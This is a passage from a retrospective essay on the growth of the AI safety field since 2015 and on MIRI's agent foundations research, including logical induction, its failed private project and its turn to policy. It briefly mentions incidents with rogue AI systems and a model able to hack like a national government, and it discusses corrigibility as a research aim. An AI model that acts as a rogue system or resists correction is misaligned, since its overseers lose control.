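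His figures for recent years are rough, and those for 2015 are rougher because he estimated each organization's current staff from its website and publications, then assumed it had been that size since its founding. His table lists 30 safety researchers at DeepMind, which was founded in 2010, so he counts 30 there in every year from 2010 on. If DeepMind had instead started with one and grown steadily to 30 in 2025, it would have had about 11 in 2015, 19 fewer than he counts.

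The error matters because the field was so small. Only five groups in the technical table date from 2015 or earlier, and together they have 56 FTEs, more than half of them at DeepMind. The table gives MIRI ten, but Soares's post gives three. With three for MIRI and 11 for DeepMind, the total falls to 30. A reader named Daniel, who remembered the field in 2015, had told McAleese that at most 30 people were then doing what Daniel would have called research on existential risk from AI. McAleese agreed that his own figure of about 50 was too high. The exact match is partly luck, because the 11 assumes that DeepMind's team grew steadily and nobody knows whether it did, but 30 is more believable than 56.

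"Fewer than five" is still much lower, even for a year earlier. The figure is plausible if Soares counted only people who worked full-time on the technical problem, most of whom would have been MIRI's few researchers, but it is too low if he also counted FHI's philosophers and people working on strategy. Soares chose the definition that made the starting point look smallest, which was also the one closest to MIRI's own work.

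### Was 2015 a turning point?

Most of the growth that McAleese's table shows in the year after Soares's post comes from the table's method and from wrong dates. The table lists five groups as starting in 2016, which raise the technical field from 56 FTEs to 108 and seem to support Soares. But 15 of the added FTEs are OpenAI's safety researchers, counted at their 2025 number, and another 24 belong to the university groups of Jacob Steinhardt and David Krueger, who were both still graduate students in 2016. The later curve bends around 2020.

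The grants may still have succeeded, because a student can take a decade to become the head of a research group. At least six of the 37 recipients from 2015 founded or lead groups that appear in McAleese's tables: Russell, Steinhardt, Evans, Grace, Paul Christiano and Vincent Conitzer. Their groups had fewer than 40 of the 1,100 FTEs in 2025. Five of the six had been in San Juan before FLI invited any applications, so the grants helped them but did not recruit them to the field.

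Hadfield-Menell's career is better evidence for what Soares hoped. He was a doctoral student when he worked on the Berkeley project, and he now leads an alignment group of about ten people at MIT. If the grants started careers, they probably did so mostly for students like him, whose names are not in FLI's list of winners.

Much of the later growth has little to do with 2015. The largest technical entry in McAleese's table is the AI Security Institute, which the British government founded in 2023, and the next largest is Anthropic, founded in 2021. Public alarm about language models and the commercial value of reliable ones explain these two organizations better than the grant competition does.

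The field may now be larger than McAleese estimated. One reader noticed that he had repeatedly raised his estimates for past years as he found people he had missed, and suggested that he was still missing between a third and half of the people in the field. His figures are also more than a year old. If the technical field kept growing at his estimated rate of 21 percent a year, it would have had about 730 FTEs by late 2026, but nobody has counted them.

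Another reader compared this growth with that of AI capabilities researchers, whose numbers seemed to be rising by 30 to 40 percent a year. Going from 30 FTEs in 2015 to about 600 in 2025 takes growth of 35 percent a year, so safety research may have grown at roughly the same rate. In that case, safety researchers are about as badly outnumbered as they were when Soares wrote his post. McAleese's figures show them falling further behind, but his inflated numbers for the early years make the growth since then look slower than it was.

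## MIRI's plans for itself and what became of them

Soares told donors in July 2015 that MIRI had plenty of ideas and lacked only the people and money to pursue them. MIRI later got both, so this is the easiest of his three hopes to test. It spent $1.65 million in 2015, according to Open Philanthropy, and $7.7 million in 2020, when its team was largest, according to MIRI (2025).

The ideas belonged to a program called agent foundations. MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016) lists three groups of problems in the program. High reliability covers how an ideal reasoner should handle facts it has not had time to work out, choose between actions, and decide whether to trust another reasoner as capable as itself. Error tolerance means building systems that stay safe when their designers have made mistakes, especially "corrigible" systems, which accept correction. Value specification means getting human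 goals into a machine.

Soares (2016) explained in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* that MIRI's researchers chose problems by imagining they were designing a safe system on a computer the size of Jupiter and looking for obstacles they still could not overcome. They did not expect future AI to run on formal logic, but they used a lot of it because it is the main tool mathematics has for handling claims such as "this program outputs 7".

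### An oracle that answers questions about itself

One of the results Soares named in the MIRI post was a theory of reflective oracles, developed with Paul Christiano. The theory deals with the circularity that arises when two equally clever agents try to predict each other, since each has to predict a prediction of itself.

An oracle here is a box that answers questions of the form "will this program output 1 with a probability above one half?" No oracle can give a definite, correct answer to every such question, because a program can query the oracle about itself, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Either answer would be wrong.

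A reflective oracle avoids the paradox because it may answer at random when the true probability is exactly at the threshold. If it answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time. The probability is then exactly at the threshold of one half, where the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

This also works for two agents. In the game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Agents that ask a reflective oracle about each other will each show heads half the time, which is the equilibrium strategy in game theory. Game theorists usually assume such behavior, whereas MIRI's researchers had derived it from how each agent reasons. In 2016 Jan Leike and two MIRI researchers used reflective oracles to solve an old problem about how rational players can learn to predict one another. The result clarified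 a theory but gave engineers nothing to build, because no real computer can fully implement such an oracle.

### The first two years of growth

MIRI's summer fundraiser brought in $632,011, enough for the first two of its five targets. Soares (2015) counted 263 donors. Contributions for the year totaled $1,584,109, up 28 percent on 2014. FLI's grant program awarded $250,000 over three years for agent foundations, and MIRI administered two smaller grants, one for AI Impacts and one of $36,750 for Ramana Kumar's work on self-reference. About a tenth of MIRI's income in 2015 came from FLI. MIRI was not yet attracting many wealthy donors, and the investor Peter Thiel stopped giving that year.

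MIRI had a goal of about ten researchers. The research team grew from three to six, while Soares gave up research to run the institute. He had expected a few hires from the summer programs. The programs led to two job offers, and one of the recipients, Scott Garrabrant, joined in December.

MIRI (2017) compared its progress in each area with what it had expected:

| Area | 2015, expected | 2015, actual | 2016, expected | 2016, actual |
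|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about unproved facts, and learning from inside the world | modest | sizable | sizable | sizable |
| Decision theory | modest | modest | modest | modest |
| Trust in equally capable reasoners | modest | modest | limited | modest to strong |
| Error tolerance | modest | limited | modest | limited |
| Value specification | limited | limited | modest | weak to modest |

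MIRI graded its own work, so the differences between the grades are more informative than the grades themselves. It gave its highest grades to its work on abstract reasoning and its lowest to its work on correction and human values, where a result would have been most useful to AI developers. MIRI's priorities explain some of this for 2015, but it had planned to put more effort into both weak areas in 2016 and still fell short. In its review of 2015, MIRI suggested that corrigibility might be harder than it had thought, or might have to wait for a better theory of uncertainty.

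### Logical induction

MIRI soon had that theory, and Garrabrant was mainly responsible for it. Standard probability theory treats everything that follows from known facts as certain, so someone who knows the rules of arithmetic should already assign a probability of 0 or 1 to the billionth digit of π being an 8. MIRI wanted a way to assign sensible probabilities before anyone has done the calculation.

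Such probabilities should be consistent with logic, so that the probabilities of two claims that cannot both be true never add up to more than 1. They should also reflect patterns, so that a reasoner that has seen many digits of π comes to expect 3s and 8s equally often. By early 2016 MIRI had a separate algorithm for each requirement, but the two seemed incompatible.

Garrabrant found one algorithm, called logical induction, that meets both requirements. It works like a stock market in which each mathematical claim is a share that pays $1 if true, and the share's price is the claim's probability. Suppose the price of "this digit is an 8" stays at 20 cents for one digit after another. A trader can keep selling these shares at a profit, because only about a tenth of them will pay out. A logical inductor sets its prices so that no trader with a feasible strategy can make unlimited profits while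 risking a limited sum. Many kinds of sensible reasoning follow from this condition, including reasonable trust in one's own beliefs.

MIRI called this possibly its most significant technical result. It also helped with the problem of trusting equally capable reasoners, which MIRI had planned to set aside that year. But the algorithm is far too slow to use, and it did not lead to a solution to corrigibility.

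### Open Philanthropy's review

In 2015 MIRI said it wanted outsiders to assess its research. Open Philanthropy published the first thorough assessment in September 2016. MIRI submitted five recent results, including logical induction, the two papers that led to it, and the HOL paper Soares had mentioned in his post. In that paper, Benya Fallenstein and Kumar used HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to show that each reasoner in an endless chain can trust the next, as long as they cannot keep passing on the same task forever.

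Four technical advisers, including Christiano and Dario Amodei, reviewed the papers along with seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research program. Logical induction was still confidential, so only he and Christiano reviewed it, after MIRI presented it to them.

The reviewers found most of the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The HOL paper was the main exception, and its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have done it. The advisers compared the total output with what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. One outside reviewer wrote that "these are smart guys, but they have no real computer science sensibilities," while admitting to not having read the papers carefully.

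The advisers also doubted that the research would make AI safer. Most did not think solving these problems was crucial, and they strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year, after deciding against $1.5 million a year for two years. It made the grant because it was unsure of its judgment, saw few other people working on the problem, and wanted to recognize that MIRI had been writing about value alignment since 2001. But it thought MIRI's undiplomatic manner had often made mainstream researchers more dismissive of the subject. The early outreach that Soares praised had probably both won and lost allies for the field.

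In MIRI (2016), Soares described the reviews as "generally negative" and the criticisms as reasonable. He agreed that neither paper behind logical induction was compelling by itself, but argued that the conflict between them had pointed toward the better result. In his longer comments, he attributed the disagreement to his beliefs that it would be very hard to align a highly capable system without understanding in principle how it reasons, and that basic research could change which kind of advanced AI people built first.

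A year later Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, about half of MIRI's budget, largely because an outstanding machine learning researcher had reviewed logical induction very favorably. Open Philanthropy's advisers were still skeptical on balance, but Open Philanthropy now saw a stronger case that the research had a small but real chance of being extremely valuable. Good Ventures, which funds Open Philanthropy's grants, lists a further $2,652,500 to MIRI over two years. MIRI also kept hiring, and reported eight additional research staff in two years, close to its target of ten (MIRI 2019).

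### Private research

Much of this money and staff went into new work that MIRI had begun in 2017. In MIRI's *2018 Update*, Soares described the work's most ambitious aim, an alternative to gradient descent. Gradient descent trains nearly all modern AI by making many small adjustments to a network to improve its answers. MIRI wanted a method that was just as general but produced systems people could understand and direct.

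Soares said that at least one of the new directions drew heavily on approaches he had considered in 2015. Fallenstein had begun a forerunner of the work around the same time. The new research was therefore partly a test of the ideas Soares had offered to donors in 2015.

Outsiders could not follow the test, because MIRI now kept most of its results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. Soares worried that insights into safe AI might also help people build more powerful AI, and he had noticed that researchers thought more freely in private. He acknowledged that secrecy would make it harder to recruit, raise money and get useful criticism. But he wrote that MIRI could now accept these drawbacks because money was less scarce and outreach was less of a strength for it than in the "pre-Puerto-Rico days", before the successes he had celebrated in 2015.

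Soares was hopeful in 2018 and wrote that nobody on the team expected the research "to die soon". Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy*, he wrote that the project had "largely failed", since neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to make it their main work. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the subject was too difficult, or the theory was wrong. Outsiders cannot settle this because they have not seen most of the work. Soares's verdict is credible, though, since he had little to gain from it.

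Agent foundations work continued on a smaller scale. In 2020 Garrabrant published a new way of describing the boundary between an agent and its environment, and Vanessa Kosoy worked on reasoners that may not have considered the true explanation of what they see. But MIRI did not try to expand the agent foundations team over the next two years.

### From research to public warnings

In January 2024 Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. MIRI had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time (MIRI, 2024). After ChatGPT, the public and politicians had also taken the danger more seriously than MIRI had expected. Its main aim was now an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI.

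Soares, who became MIRI's president, had changed his mind even more. In 2015 he had been trying to hire a few more mathematicians, but he and Yudkowsky had since come to believe that people should find ways to enhance human intelligence before trying to solve alignment.

Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI colleague, disagreed in a footnote to the announcement, arguing that research was still what the institute did best in the longer run. A reader who also disagreed estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to the problem, many of them with similar assumptions. If so, their lack of success is weak evidence about whether the problem can be solved.

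The new strategy's biggest success was a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. It reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. Some journalists called it essential and others dismissed it. By the end of that year MIRI had about seven people working on communications and supported only a small amount of alignment research.

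In December 2025 MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years. It raised $3.4 million toward a goal of $6 million, including $1.6 million in matching funds, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). Early in 2026 an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and of Good Ventures, gave $10 million. Moskovitz's gift equaled what Musk had pledged to the whole field in 2015, but by the time it arrived, MIRI had given up most of the research that Soares had asked donors to fund that year.

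### The view from 2026

MIRI announced in autumn 2026 that "the global conversation on AI has begun." It pointed to a resignation at Anthropic, a series of incidents with rogue AI systems, and calls from company heads and employees to slow down. In another statement from that period, MIRI described the danger as only recently known in the policy world. In 2015 Soares had written as if the subject had already reached the mainstream, but he was thinking mainly of researchers and famous businessmen. MIRI now wanted to persuade governments and voters.

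Soares had become much gloomier in public. His September essay, *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (2026), called for immediate action on the warning signs. In October he said he had not paid into his retirement account for a decade, according to Tech Times' *AI Safety Leader Stops 401(k) Contributions* (2026). If that is right, he stopped around 2016, while MIRI was still growing and he was defending its research to Open Philanthropy. His private expectations may never have been as cheerful as those in his 2015 post.

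### Did the research fail, or did time run short?

MIRI's own explanation combines the two. In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) concluded that alignment research, including its own, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". Whether research is too slow depends on how much time is left. Five disappointing years would be normal for a new branch of mathematics if nobody needed the answer for half a century, and in 2020 Soares still had some hope for the theory behind the failed project. But MIRI came to think that little time was left. When it polled its researchers in 2023, most expected general AI within about nine years. In *The Problem* (2024), MIRI went further, declining to rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two.

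In June 2015, Soares had set the goal of understanding within five years how to build a safe, general AI with *unlimited* computing power. At the end of 2020, MIRI still did not know how, despite a much larger team and budget. Lack of time cannot explain this failure, however, because the question was theoretical and its answer did not depend on how fast AI companies were moving.

MIRI had also considered short timelines early on. In 2016 it started a second research program, led by Jessica Taylor, on aligning advanced machine learning systems. According to a comment on *MIRI update and fundraising case*, this program assumed that there might be little time and that advanced AI would resemble the deep learning of the day. It made limited progress in its first year, and in 2017 MIRI turned its main effort to replacing gradient descent. Companies kept using gradient descent. *If Anyone Builds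 It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) describes AI agents that can do hours of programming by themselves and a model that can hack as well as a national government.

Logical induction and reflective oracles answered real questions, so it would be too harsh to say that agent foundations as a whole failed. But these results did not lead to a way of building safe AI, and neither did the more practical work that MIRI hoped would. The research had fallen short before time ran out, so lack of time better explains why MIRI did not start again than why its first attempt did not succeed.
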